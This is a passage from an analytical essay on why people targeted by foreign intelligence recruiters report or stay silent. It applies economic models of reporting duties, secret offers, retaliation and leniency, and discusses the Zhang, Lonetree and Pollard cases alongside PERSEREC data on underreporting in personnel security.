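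That perverse result occurs only if the penalty for spying stays the same. If the authorities also impose the sanction for silence on the spies they catch, *F* rises from 50 to 70, accepting is worth −6 to the anxious engineer, and silence is best again. But an extra workplace penalty may barely deter a person who already risks decades in prison.

Making reporting less burdensome avoids this problem, because the burden, *c*, counts against reporting in both comparisons. If *c* were 2 instead of 6 for the anxious engineer, reporting would be worth −1 and would beat accepting. Lowering *c* may also be a more efficient way than raising *S* to get people to report instead of staying silent. With *q* at 0.1, cutting *c* by 1 has the same effect on that choice as raising *S* by 10. If the authorities discover only one silent refusal in a hundred, the equivalent increase in *S* is 100. The true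 chance of discovery is probably low, since someone who ignores a message leaves little for an investigator to find. For retirees outside the reporting rules, *S* is zero, and only the reward and *c* matter.

The sanction can still affect the engineer in debt indirectly, because the comfortable engineer's report may lead investigators to the recruiter and then to the people who accepted. If such reports double *p* to 0.4, accepting is worth −6 to the engineer in debt, who would then refuse. With the higher sanction, that engineer would also report. Reports from targets may have worked this way against the fake consultancies of 2026, though it is unclear whether they led the FBI to the recruits as well as to the websites.

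All of this assumes that the target recognizes the approach, roughly knows the odds, compares the options by their average outcome and chooses only once. The last assumption is the least realistic. Online recruits make a series of small choices, each slightly worse than the one before. By the time they see what is happening, they may have something to confess, which makes reporting riskier for them unless a leniency rule offsets that risk.

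### When an approach pays for the recruiter

The recruiter does not know which kind of engineer the target is. Let *a* be the chance that the target accepts, *g* the recruiter's gain from an acceptance, *r* the chance that the target reports, and *L* the recruiter's loss from a report. If the recruiter loses nothing by making the approach or by meeting a silent refusal, the recruiter expects a net gain only if *ag > rL*.

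Suppose 5% of targets accept, and the recruiter gains 100 units of value from each acceptance and loses 50 from each report. The expected gain per approach is then 5 and the expected loss is 50 times the reporting rate, so the recruiter loses on average if more than 10% of targets report. Most targets can stay silent and the duty will still deter the recruiter. If only 1% of targets accept, that threshold falls to 2%.

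The size of the recruiter's loss matters just as much. An intelligence officer under diplomatic cover may lose a posting and a career abroad after one report, whereas the operator of a fake consultancy may lose only a domain name. If a report loses the recruiter 5 instead of 50, the approach is worth making even if every target who doesn't accept reports it, since the expected loss is 95% of 5, which is less than the expected gain of 5. Reports therefore deter this kind of recruiter only if investigators use them to do more damage, for example by tracing the payment accounts or finding the other recruits.

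The authorities can also try to make an agreement less likely by making the two sides distrust each other. Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, design such a scheme against bribery. The scheme deliberately gives the parties private information, so each has reason to fear that the other is agreeing only because the deal is a bad one, much as a buyer suspects a used car that its owner is eager to sell. Stapenhurst and Clausen show that the scheme blocks bribes however the parties negotiate.

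Counterintelligence offers a rough parallel. The FBI's letter from "Vladimir" to the retired submarine specialist Robert Hoffman gave other clearance holders a reason to wonder who is really behind an offer. Recruiters, in turn, have to worry about double agents, who appear to work for one intelligence service while another directs them. But Stapenhurst and Clausen's designer can set the rules for both parties, whereas no government can set them for a foreign service.

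### Approaching many people

A recruiter who approaches more people gives more people the chance to report. If 20 targets decide independently and each has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). It rises to over 99.9% if each has a 30% chance of reporting, and is still about 33% if each has only a 2% chance.

Whether this deters the recruiter depends on how much investigators uncover from one report. Using the same values as before (5% accept, a gain of 100 each, a loss of 50), if the first report causes a loss of 50 and also exposes everyone who accepted, the break-even reporting rate falls from 10% to about 5.5%. Now suppose that the first report causes a loss of 50, later ones cause no further loss, and the people who accepted stay hidden. The recruiter then comes out ahead on average at any reporting rate, because 20 approaches bring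 an expected gain of 100 against a loss of at most 50. A security office that files each report separately, without looking for the recruiter's other targets, leaves the recruiter in this second position.

The 12% figure also assumes that targets decide independently, which is doubtful. Everyone who answers the same advertisement sees the same cover story, so a convincing one may persuade them all. Colleagues also share training and a security officer. Suppose the average reporting rate is 30%, but it is 55% for half of all campaigns and 5% for the other half. The chance that none of the 20 targets reports is then about 18%, compared with under 0.1% if they decide independently. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the campaigns where reporting is rare, so an agency that knows only its average rate could badly overestimate its protection.

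Silence can also spread because people have less reason to report if they expect others to stay silent. In the engineers' case, *q* rises when others report, since another target's report may lead investigators to the recruiter's messages. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find a similar dependence in a model where one offender may abuse several people and faces a punishment that is large relative to the benefit of the crime. An offender who has abused one person has less reason to risk abusing another. A victim therefore has reason to think that the others have nothing to report, and hesitates to be the only accuser. As a result, reports in the model convey almost no information, and crime is common. Pei and Strulovici suggest reducing the punishment as one remedy.

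Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find a similar breakdown when witnesses risk retaliation and a court adds up their accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offense. The result probably applies less to mass recruitment. Someone who gets a suspicious job offer online can assume that many others got it too, so reporting should feel less lonely. Investigators can also check a single report against payment records and messages, so they don't need to infer guilt from the number of accusers.

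Support from others may matter more when the reported conduct is ambiguous. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), which models reporting in the British health service, assumes that the body receiving reports lacks the resources to investigate them all. That body upholds reports of the gravest violations and dismisses trivial ones whether or not colleagues support them, but colleagues' support can change its decision on reports in between. A report of a paid consulting offer that has not yet led to a request for secrets would fall in that middle range.

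Careful selection also makes the duty to report less effective. A recruiter who spends months on assessment might find five people who each have only a 2% chance of reporting, which leaves about a 90% chance that none of them reports. If the same care raises the chance of acceptance to 20%, each approach has an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 1. A recruiter who advertises widely knows less about each person, but advertising also selects, because people who reply to an offer of easy paid work presumably want the money more than those who ignore it.

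### Separate offers to members of a group

The discussion so far has assumed that targets affect one another only by reporting. A recruiter may also want to recruit several members of one team, and a member who is tempted to accept will wonder what the others will do. Economists have studied this problem mostly in business settings, where one party makes separate offers to several people.

In Segal (1999), *Contracting with Externalities*, a "principal" makes an offer to each of several "agents," and each acceptance affects the other agents' welfare. An agent accepts if accepting is at least as good for it as refusing while everyone else accepts. The principal's profit is therefore the total gain to all parties minus the sum of what each agent would get by refusing alone, so the principal has an incentive to make refusal worse.

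In one of Segal's examples, a seller asks buyers to promise not to buy from any rival. Each signature makes it less likely that a rival enters the market. A buyer who expects enough others to sign to keep rivals out gains nothing by refusing, and may sign for almost no payment, even though all the buyers would have been better off refusing together. Another example is the "yellow dog" contract, in which workers individually agree not to join a union that would strengthen their joint bargaining position.

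*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024), a lecture that restates Segal's later results, gives an example of how unequal offers can guarantee acceptance. Two agents each lose 1 if both accept and 2 if they accept alone. If the agents are engineers approached by a recruiter, one who accepts alone is in more danger because the other might talk. If the recruiter offers each of them 1, both accepting is a stable outcome, but so is both refusing, since neither wants to accept alone. The recruiter can guarantee that both accept by offering slightly more than 2 to one engineer, who will then accept whatever the other does, and slightly more than 1 to the other, who knows the first will accept. These offers total about 3, whereas equal offers would have to be about 2 each, or 4 in total, to give the same guarantee.

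This is the divide-and-conquer strategy. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* extends it to a large class of models in which the principal ranks the agents and secures their acceptance one by one. Spier and Che's *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (2008) models a defendant who makes separate settlement offers to plaintiffs with fixed litigation costs. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the shortfall grows with the size of the group.

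The strategy works only if one agent's acceptance affects the others' eagerness to accept in a particular way. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies a ban on the principal offering different terms to different agents. The ban reduces total trade when agents become more eager to accept as others accept, but has little or no effect when they become less eager. Recruits could fit either case. A second spy on the same team provides cover for the first, but may also make the first one's information less valuable and add another person who could confess.

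The theory does not generally support the idea that secrecy is what splits the group. In Halac's example, the first engineer's generous offer reassures the second only if the second knows about it. Segal (1999) finds that the principal can never do better with private offers than with public offers that the principal is committed to honor. That result assumes that an agent who receives an unexpected offer still believes the others got the offers everyone expected. Under the same assumption, *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private.

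Secrecy can help a principal whose promises are credible. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) studies a firm that pays workers bonuses if a joint project succeeds. Suppose there are two workers, effort costs each of them 1, and a worker who makes no effort still completes their task half the time. If bonuses are public, the firm must offer about 4 to one worker and 2 to the other to be sure that both make an effort. If bonuses are private and neither worker knows who has the stronger incentive, about 2.67 each is enough, so the total falls from 6 to about 5.33. The saving disappears if workers can prove their offers to each other, because in one equilibrium they all do so and the firm does no better than with public bonuses.

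A foreign intelligence service seems closer to Segal's principal than to this firm, because its recruits cannot sue for their money or check what it has promised anyone else. Targets who don't know about each other also cannot compare stories, warn each other or back up each other's reports. This is the more obvious advantage of secrecy to a recruiter, but it is not part of these models.

But telling colleagues about an offer does not always help. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the exclusive-contract problem in an experiment with participants as sellers and buyers. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, communication between buyers made exclusion succeed less often and led to more generous offers. When the seller could make different offers, communication made exclusion more likely, and sellers used divide-and-conquer offers more often. They also found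 that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude profitably, which fits the theory better than the popular idea of secrecy does.

A report to a security officer can do more than a conversation between colleagues, because the officer can change the payoff of each choice. Suppose a reporting duty makes the second engineer in Halac's example likely to report, so the first engineer would lose 5 instead of 2 by accepting alone. The recruiter must then offer about 5 to one engineer and 1 to the other, raising the cost of guaranteed cooperation from 3 to about 6. The officer can also warn the rest of the team before they receive an offer.

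### Fear of retaliation

Reporting is harder when those reported can retaliate. A coworker who recruits for a foreign service may be able to ruin a colleague's career, and the service may threaten the colleague's relatives in its country. The risk of retaliation raises *c* in the target's model, by an amount that depends partly on how the authorities respond to reports.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who may report the agent. The principal cannot verify the monitor's report, and the agent can credibly threaten to retaliate if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes whenever a report arrives and never otherwise, any intervention reveals to the agent that the monitor reported, so the threat of retaliation keeps the monitor silent.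 A principal who responds too readily to reports may therefore stop receiving them, and does better by deliberately weakening the link between reports and interventions.

For example, suppose a coworker threatens a colleague with a harm of 10 if investigators appear, and the colleague values reporting at 6. If investigators always come after a report and never come without one, reporting leads to an expected harm of 10, which is more than 6, so the colleague stays silent. Now suppose they come 80% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one. The colleague's expected harm is 8 after reporting and 3 after staying silent. Reporting adds 5, which is less than 6, so the colleague reports.

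The coworker also learns less from an investigation. If one colleague in ten reports, only about 23% of investigations follow a report. To keep the threat credible, the coworker would have to punish a colleague who had most likely said nothing, and such retaliation is burdensome and conspicuous. But with blurring, the authorities in the example investigate 30% of the cases without a report and fail to follow up one report in five. That failure would be hard to accept if the report concerned an active spy.

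Confidential channels alone may not provide this protection. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that an employee who reports in confidence to an independent auditor can still be exposed if the auditor investigates soon afterward. The paper compares two histories that are identical except for one person's report, and looks for audit schedules that protect that report while still using the information. A security office could similarly combine its follow-up with routine interviews or a scheduled review. An agency that requires reports within 24 hours can wait longer before visibly acting on them.

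How well a reporter's identity can be hidden from a foreign recruiter depends on the number of targets. An operator who has written to several hundred applicants cannot easily tell which of them went to the FBI. An officer who has spent a year cultivating one person will suspect that person as soon as anything goes wrong. Random inspections do little to protect a sole target, so the authorities may have to avoid any response the recruiter could notice.

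## Leniency for people who report after a first mistake

Reporting a contact becomes harder once the target has done something wrong. A report on the first day describes only what a stranger did, but after the target has written two papers for pay and handed over an internal document, it is partly a confession. This helps recruiters who proceed by small steps.

A strict duty to report can discourage people from reporting once they have missed the deadline. A soldier who must report a contact within 24 hours is in breach by the third day, even if he has sent the recruiter only pleasantries, and he can no longer report without admitting that he is late. A leniency rule, which reduces or waives punishment for people who come forward, is meant to keep reporting worthwhile for him.

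### What a first disclosure does to the choice

The comfortable engineer in the earlier model never wanted the recruiter's money and reported the approach once the sanction for silence was high enough. Now suppose she sent the client an internal document before she understood who the client was, and the penalty for this is 10. She is certain to receive that penalty if she reports. If she just stops replying, there is a 10% chance that she receives both that penalty and the sanction of 30 for silence.

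| Situation | Report | Stop replying | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has disclosed nothing | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| She has sent the document | −12 | −4 | −5 |
| The recruiter also threatens to expose her | −12 | −20 | −5 |
| The same threat, but people who report pay 1 instead of 10 | −3 | −20 | −5 |

After disclosing the document, her best option is to quit quietly. A harsher penalty for the disclosure would not help, because doubling it to 20 would make reporting worse by 10 and quitting worse by only 1.

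The third row assumes that the recruiter's threat raises the chance of discovery to 50% if she quits, which makes continuing her best option. Leniency makes the threat ineffective, because she can confess before anyone exposes her and lose little by it. Herbig found that few known spies acted because of threats, but leniency also helps when there is no threat, since reporting (−3) is still better for her than quitting quietly (−4).

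### Zhang's consulting contract

On June 22, 2026, China's Ministry of State Security published a case in which the target eventually reported. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) relays the ministry's account. A researcher surnamed Zhang had worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China. While doing postdoctoral research abroad, he met Bu, a foreigner who claimed to be a project manager at an investment consultancy. Bu treated him to dinners, gifts and trips, praised his talent and offered him well-paid work as an adviser. The assignments concerned academic topics in Zhang's field, so he signed a contract.

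Shortly before Zhang finished, Bu learned that Zhang was about to join a defense research institute in China and introduced him to Mai, supposedly the firm's head there. The questions moved on to Zhang's earlier research and then to the progress of classified projects. Zhang disclosed some internal information from his doctoral years. According to the ministry, he did so out of regard for the friendship and the signed agreement. Signing a contract can make a person feel that refusing would break their word.

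At his new job, Zhang received repeated counterespionage training. When Bu and Mai casually asked about the core components of a piece of equipment, he became suspicious, changed the subject and ended the conversation. He then tried to end the arrangement by not cooperating. They kept reassuring him but eventually broke off contact. Zhang told his employer about this during a routine one-on-one discussion, and the employer alerted state security. Investigators concluded that both men worked for a foreign intelligence service, which had picked Zhang out when he first arrived abroad.

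Zhang therefore withdrew and said nothing at first, which is the response in the table's second row. The training seems to have helped him recognize the approach, but he reported it only when his employer gave him an occasion to talk. By then the contact was over, and the authorities had lost the chance to monitor it or use it to pass on false information.

The ministry said it did not pursue him because he had reported voluntarily, he had not known who the two men were while he was abroad, he had cut off contact when he noticed suspicious signs, and the information had not caused serious harm.

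Outsiders cannot check the ministry's account, because it gives only surnames and identifies neither the employer nor the foreign country. The ministry also has an interest in persuading people that confession is safe, and it released the case amid a run of public warnings that month. It would be unlikely to publicize a case in which someone confessed and still went to prison. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the ministry usually treats people who confess, though it is good evidence of what the ministry wants them to expect.

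Under Article 55 of China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, a person who has committed espionage and then surrenders, or gives the authorities valuable help, may receive a lighter punishment or none. Major help earns a reward. The article also covers people who were coerced or tricked abroad into joining an espionage or hostile organization and then acted against China's security. The authorities may decline to pursue them if they show remorse and promptly give a truthful account, either to a Chinese mission abroad or, after their return, to state security directly or through their employer.

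Zhang's case resembles this last situation, although it is doubtful that a consulting contract amounts to joining an organization. He might also have worried about the word "promptly," since he had waited until the recruiters gave up. The ministry counted the amount of harm in his favor, but the article does not mention it. The authorities "may" decline to pursue someone but do not have to, so reading the law beforehand would have encouraged someone in Zhang's position without guaranteeing him leniency.

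### Clayton Lonetree

American authorities were much harsher with a Marine who confessed in 1986, though he had done much more. Sergeant Clayton Lonetree was a guard at the US embassy in Moscow when he began a romance with Violetta Seina, a Soviet employee there. He eventually passed information to a Soviet agent he knew as "Uncle Sasha." After the Marine Corps moved him to the embassy in Vienna, he continued with another agent, "George."

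Lonetree seems to have felt trapped before he came forward. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports the testimony of a West German who befriended him in Vienna that spring. According to the friend, Lonetree said that he was in great trouble and that a KGB agent was pressing him for secrets.

On December 14, 1986, at a Christmas party in Vienna, Lonetree approached an American intelligence officer, whom the courts call "Big John," and admitted his involvement with Soviet intelligence. *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), published by ADST, an oral-history association for diplomats, reports that he was arrested immediately. The court record differs, and is more discouraging for anyone thinking of confessing. In the 1990 appeal decision *United States v. Lonetree*, Chief Judge Byrne describes six debriefings over ten days with a second officer, "Little John," at a Vienna hotel. During that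 time Lonetree came and went freely and kept guarding the embassy. After the last session, on Christmas Eve, Little John introduced him to Naval Investigative Service agents, who took him into custody.

Little John had assured Lonetree that his information would stay confidential. The prosecution used it anyway, and the Court of Military Appeals upheld its use in 1992. Judge Sentelle, in *United States v. Lonetree*, reasoned that a false promise makes a confession inadmissible only if a superior or someone acting in a law enforcement capacity made the promise, and the intelligence officers were neither. The same court had earlier thrown out a sailor's confession because a senior noncommissioned officer had promised that he would not "get in trouble." A promise from Lonetree's own commander might therefore have protected him more than one from the officers he chose to trust. A separate opinion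 in the case called the use of his statements to the two officers an error, but a harmless one, because he had later confessed fully to the naval investigators.

In August 1987 a court-martial convicted Lonetree of 13 violations, including identifying covert American agents, handing over floor plans of both embassies and failing to report his contacts with citizens of communist-controlled countries. It sentenced him to 30 years in prison and a dishonorable discharge. The Los Angeles Times' *Lonetree Makes Deal for Cut in Sentence* describes an agreement to take off five years in return for a full account of his spying. The base commander made that cut in May 1988, citing Lonetree's "total cooperation" in debriefings after the trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marines Cut 5 Years of Lonetree's Sentence* (1988). The reduction thus rewarded his cooperation after conviction rather than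 his decision to come forward. Further cuts reduced the sentence to 15 years, and Deseret News' *Marine to Leave Prison but He Won't Shed Legacy* reports his release after nearly nine.

Part of Lonetree's sentence may have been due more to bad legal advice than to official policy. Sentelle noted that Lonetree's crimes "came to light only by his own voluntary disclosure" and that a plea bargain might have resulted in 10 years. His military lawyer thought plea talks should start at 5 to 10 years. His civilian lawyers apparently wanted three at most and, according to Lonetree, assured him that he would win at trial. The court set the sentence aside so that a hearing could determine whether their advice had lost him a better deal.

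The Lonetree and Zhang cases are too different for a fair comparison of the two countries. Lonetree knew he was dealing with Soviet agents, and Byrne found that Lonetree looked for a way out only after numerous acts of espionage. Defense lawyers claimed he had hoped to become a double agent for the United States, but prosecutors showed that he had long admired the KGB. China might well have treated someone like him no better. Still, another Marine in the same trouble in 1987 would have read that a man who turned himself in had been sentenced to 30 years. Lonetree later said the authorities had duped him into confessing.

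### Disclosure and the clearance decision

American rules reward people who come forward, mainly in decisions about their security clearances. *SEAD 4*, a directive from the director of national intelligence as Security Executive Agent, sets the criteria for these decisions across the government. Under its guideline on personal conduct, someone who has hidden or falsified something can cite in their favor a prompt, good-faith effort to correct it "before being confronted with the facts."

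Prompt reporting also counts in a person's favor under the guideline on foreign influence, according to a summary by the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group. Another firm, Tully Legal, advises in *Foreign Contact Reporting Requirements for Security Clearance Holders* that a prompt report often counts as mitigation in itself, whereas failing to report can raise a personal-conduct concern on top of the foreign contact.

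Three hypothetical engineers each accepted $1,500 from a fake consultancy for a harmless paper. The first reports it as soon as the client asks for internal material, and has a good claim to leniency. The second worries for six months and then reports it without being asked, so the claim depends on how an official reads "prompt." The third admits it when an investigator produces the payment record, and has no claim under this provision.

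Even the first engineer's clearance is not certain, because these conditions only "could" mitigate a concern. The conditions also cover only eligibility for access. If one of the engineers had passed on something classified, the same report could become evidence in a prosecution. SEAD 4 therefore works best for people whose only mistake was hiding a contact.

### Charney's way out for active spies

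David Charney, a psychiatrist in Alexandria, Virginia, has proposed "reconciliation" for people who have gone much further. He has treated CIA personnel for decades and interviewed the convicted spies Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts. The website of his project, NOIR, describes a new National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation that would help active American spies turn themselves in.

Charney describes a spy as "one of the loneliest people in the world," completely dependent on the handler. Such a person may want to stop but have nobody safe to tell. Lonetree's behavior fits this description fairly well. He bypassed his chain of command and confided in an intelligence officer at a party, which suggests he saw no obvious place to go for help.

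The evidence for this idea is thin, however. Much of what Charney knows about spies comes from those who got caught. Prisoners may exaggerate in hindsight how much they wanted to stop, and Hanssen, for one, spied for more than 20 years.

A new office would also have to overcome distrust. NOIR summarizes a Defense Department study of cleared employees who needed help with personal problems. The department already had policies to get them into counseling, but employees often suspected that they would lose their clearances if they attended, and some paid for help elsewhere. If people doubt an official promise about counseling, they will probably doubt one about espionage, especially if they have heard of Lonetree.

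### How large the discount should be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how far the authorities can reduce the penalty for people who confess without weakening deterrence. In the basic model, the authorities examine people at random with probability *p* and impose a penalty *s* on any offender they find. The expected penalty is *ps*, and people offend if they gain at least that much. If those who confess instead pay a smaller, certain penalty *r* and avoid examination, offenders will confess as long as *r* is no higher than *ps*. When the two are equal, the expected penalty is unchanged, so the same people offend, but they all confess. The authorities then need to examine only the people who don't confess.

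For example, take 1,000 people whose gains from an offense are spread evenly between 0 and 20. The authorities examine 20% of them and impose a penalty of 50 on those they catch, so the expected penalty is 10.

| Penalty for people who confess | People who offend | Offenders the authorities identify | Examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| 9.9 | 505 | 505 | 99 |
| 5 | 750 | 750 | 50 |
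| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A penalty of 9.9, slightly below the expected penalty of 10, leads five more people to offend. But the authorities learn of 505 offenders instead of 100 and conduct half as many examinations.

People who confess in this example pay about a fifth of the full penalty, which looks like an enormous discount. The right discount depends on the risk of getting caught. If that risk is 1%, the discount has to be 99%, but if it is 80%, a 20% discount is enough. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the less evidence the police have when someone confesses, the larger the reduction should be. They also think that actual reductions are often too small to persuade people to confess.

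For example, if Lonetree had expected 30 years in prison if caught and 25 if he confessed, confessing would have shortened his expected time in prison only if his chance of getting caught was above 83%. Even if he had expected only 15 years for confessing, that chance would have had to be above 50%. Nobody knows what it really was, but the authorities had no case against him until he spoke.

The type of penalty also affects whether people confess. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that the first year in prison hurts more than each additional one. If so, most people would find a certain six years worse than a 20% chance of 30 years, even though the expected sentence is the same. A short prison sentence may therefore lead to fewer confessions than a heavy fine and the loss of a career.

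Their model also assumes that the authorities do not know whether an offense has occurred. When an agency is already looking for the source of a leak, a confession is worth more because it ends the search and clears the colleagues under suspicion.

### Would leniency encourage people to try spying?

The last two rows of the table support the objection that generous leniency encourages people to try betrayal. In the model, a free pardon removes all deterrence because everyone can commit the offense, confess and keep what they gained. A government could reduce this problem by making people who confess surrender every payment, so that a pardon leaves them no richer than if they had refused. Confiscation does not remove other rewards, such as a lover's approval or the satisfaction of serving a cause, but few people who spy for those reasons are likely to plan on confessing.

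The objection is also weaker for people like Zhang. Someone who believes that the client is an ordinary consultancy is not deciding whether to spy, so a lighter penalty for spies cannot tempt them to do it. The lighter penalty might make them less careful about checking who the client is, but that seems less harmful than never getting their report.

A calculating spy is harder to deal with, because he could take money for years and confess only when investigators come close. The model doesn't cover this case because it includes only one offense and one chance to confess. SEAD 4's requirement to come forward before a confrontation helps, but a spy may notice suspicion well before anyone confronts him. It would be better to shrink the discount in punishment over time once the person understands what is going on, which would give them a reason to report sooner. The discount should never reach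 zero, or the people who have spied longest would have no reason to stop.

Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar result when they extend their model to offenses of differing severity. The penalty for confessing rises with the harm up to a ceiling, but confessing truthfully remains the best choice for every offender. The authorities still have to check people who admit to something minor, since they may be hiding something worse. Such checks seem essential in espionage cases. Lonetree's account became more detailed with each debriefing, and naval investigators then got more information from him.

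Another objection is that leniency cannot undo the damage. If a spy has given away an agent's name, the other side still has it whether the spy confesses or is prosecuted. But an early confession can limit further harm. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill, which is easier to contain if someone reports it quickly. Similarly, an intelligence service that learns of a disclosure early may be able to get a source out of danger or abandon a compromised operation. Late accounts tend to be less useful. When Lonetree agreed to talk after his trial, an intelligence source told the Los Angeles Times that no major disclosures were likely, presumably in part because Lonetree had already told investigators so much.

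Leniency may be unfair to those whom a disclosure hurts. China's ministry addressed this by counting the lack of serious harm in Zhang's favor. But Zhang could not have known what a foreign service had done with his information, so he could not have predicted how the ministry would treat him. People can rely more easily on a rule that depends on what they knew and how soon they reported. The government could still exclude a few kinds of disclosure from a full pardon, such as the names of covert agents, as long as an offender would recognize them. Under that rule, Zhang could have expected to go free if he reported promptly. Lonetree could not have expected this, but a large enough reduction in his sentence would still have given him a reason to confess.

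## How often people report, and why they do not

Nobody outside the recruiting services knows what share of approaches the targets report, because an unreported approach usually leaves no record. The closest research comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), the Defense Department center that published Herbig's study of spies. Most of it is about peer reports, in which a coworker, supervisor, friend or relative reports someone else. It also covers drinking, debt and crime more than foreign contacts.

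### Interviews and focus groups in 2003

For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 federal agencies. They also held six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 non-supervisors at two military installations and an intelligence agency.

The managers largely agreed that self-reports were the most common, followed by reports from supervisors, and that coworkers hardly ever reported anyone. Only a tiny proportion of employees reported themselves. More than half of the agencies had hotlines, but these brought in almost no security reports. All of this rests on the managers' impressions, because none of the agencies kept figures on how people used their reporting channels. The focus group participants may also have been friendlier to security offices than the average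 employee, because a security contact at each site invited them.

People often self-reported just before a periodic reinvestigation, when an investigator was about to ask questions anyway. Zhang, the Chinese researcher, likewise told his employer about his recruiters during a routine one-on-one discussion. Some people who stay silent may be putting off a report, and a scheduled question gives them a reason to make it. But a reinvestigation every few years is much too infrequent to catch a recruitment in progress.

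In the focus groups, supervisors and coworkers said they would readily report a clear threat to security. They were much less willing to report a colleague's problems with drinking, marriage or mental health, which they could not connect with espionage. One supervisor guessed that for every alcohol or emotional problem reported, 100 go unreported. Several participants preferred to counsel and monitor the colleague themselves.

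It is easier to say in a focus group that one would report a serious breach than to report one. In an earlier opinion survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, four-fifths of the public said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, though half of those would first ask the person to stop. Case files suggest that coworkers rarely report. Fischer and Morgan (2002), whose work Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize, examined 864 cases in which the Defense Department revoked a clearance. Supervisors supplied 13% of the damaging information about military personnel and 4% to 5% of that about civilians and contractors. Coworkers supplied about 1% or less, and the people under review supplied 16% to 19% themselves.

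Investigators do not learn much more by asking people directly. In a sample of 4,721 reinvestigations, interviews with coworkers produced relevant information in only 1% to 3% of the cases that included them, and interviews with supervisors did so in 2% to 5%. Interviews with former spouses did so in 16% to 29%, although investigators seldom conducted them. Former spouses know more about a person's private life and have less reason to protect it, so the gap does not show how much coworkers withheld, and many coworkers presumably had nothing to tell.

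A survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal civil service, avoided this problem by asking employees what they had seen and then whether they had reported it. Of 13,432 respondents in 1992, 281 had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, and 35% of them reported it. Only 23 had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, but 78% of them reported it. With so few witnesses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The 78% is still the most encouraging figure in this research, and bribery is the offense in the survey that most resembles recruitment. However, these witnesses were reporting someone else's bribe, and a person who is offered one may find it harder to talk about.

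### Misconduct that never reached the security files

Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, were the first at PERSEREC to measure how much goes unreported. They took events that someone was required to report and that were already recorded in other government databases, then checked whether the Defense Department's personnel-security system contained a matching incident report.

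The events, from 2014 to 2017, were allegations of sexual assault, Army criminal investigations, positive drug tests, discharges for misconduct or addiction, and arrests, warrants and protection orders that automated checks had found. The researchers used Social Security numbers to find each person in the security system. They counted an event as reported if the person's file contained an incident in a relevant category, such as criminal conduct, within one, two or six months of the event. The incident had to come before a discharge but after any other event. Army investigations were dated only by year, so for those the researchers counted an incident in the same or the following year.

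The table uses the most generous match, which means any relevant category and the longest period.

| Event | Number of events | With a matching report | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault allegation | 9,523 | 19% | 81% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 34% | 66% |
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 9% | 91% |
| Arrest | 687 | 14% | 86% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 6% | 94% |
| Protection order | 182 | 10% | 90% |
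| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 19% | 81% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35% | 65% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 20% | 80% |

For warrants and protection orders, Dickerhoof and colleagues give a reporting rate of 14.3%, but their own counts (7 of 118 and 19 of 182) produce the lower figures shown here. Their headline range for underreporting is 65% to 99%. The 99% figure is too high because it counts only reports that a security manager filed within a month and under one category, so later reports and those filed under a neighboring category are treated as missing. The more generous match can understate underreporting by crediting an unrelated report about the same person.

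None of these events was a foreign contact. The researchers point out that no database lists people's foreign roommates, and that blackmail would come to light only by chance if the victim kept quiet. The study therefore does not show that 65% to 99% of recruitment approaches go unreported. The sample was also overwhelmingly military and left out the defense intelligence agencies.

The figures also do not measure whether coworkers keep quiet. The drug-testing program sends each positive result to the person's command within six days, so the command already knew. The failure came at the next step, when a commander or security manager should have entered the matter in the security system. Some commanders may have dealt with it locally, and the study could not show whether the missing reports did any harm.

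The drug tests, however, suggest that clearer rules may not solve the problem. A positive result leaves little to interpret, yet nine out of ten had no matching report. Discharges for drugs had a matching report about four times as often. Dickerhoof and colleagues suggest that commanders are more likely to report someone when that person shows a broader pattern of trouble or when a report supports a discharge already under way. A supervisor in the 2003 focus groups made a similar point, calling the security office the quickest way to get rid of people.

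PERSEREC does not seem to have estimated reporting rates again. Its *Selected Reports*, a list that runs to September 2024, includes later work on violence prevention, mental health and insider threats, but no newer estimate.

### Pollard, Whitworth and Wei

Jonathan Pollard was a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel. According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, his supervisor had caught him lying about his dealings with another agency and noticed that his work was late. Pollard was also requesting so many Top Secret documents that they burdened the clerk who logged them. The supervisor concluded that Pollard was a bad employee and decided to get rid of him. He suspected a security problem only after a coworker reported seeing Pollard carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building late on a Friday and get into a car with his wife. The resulting investigation led to Pollard's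 arrest.

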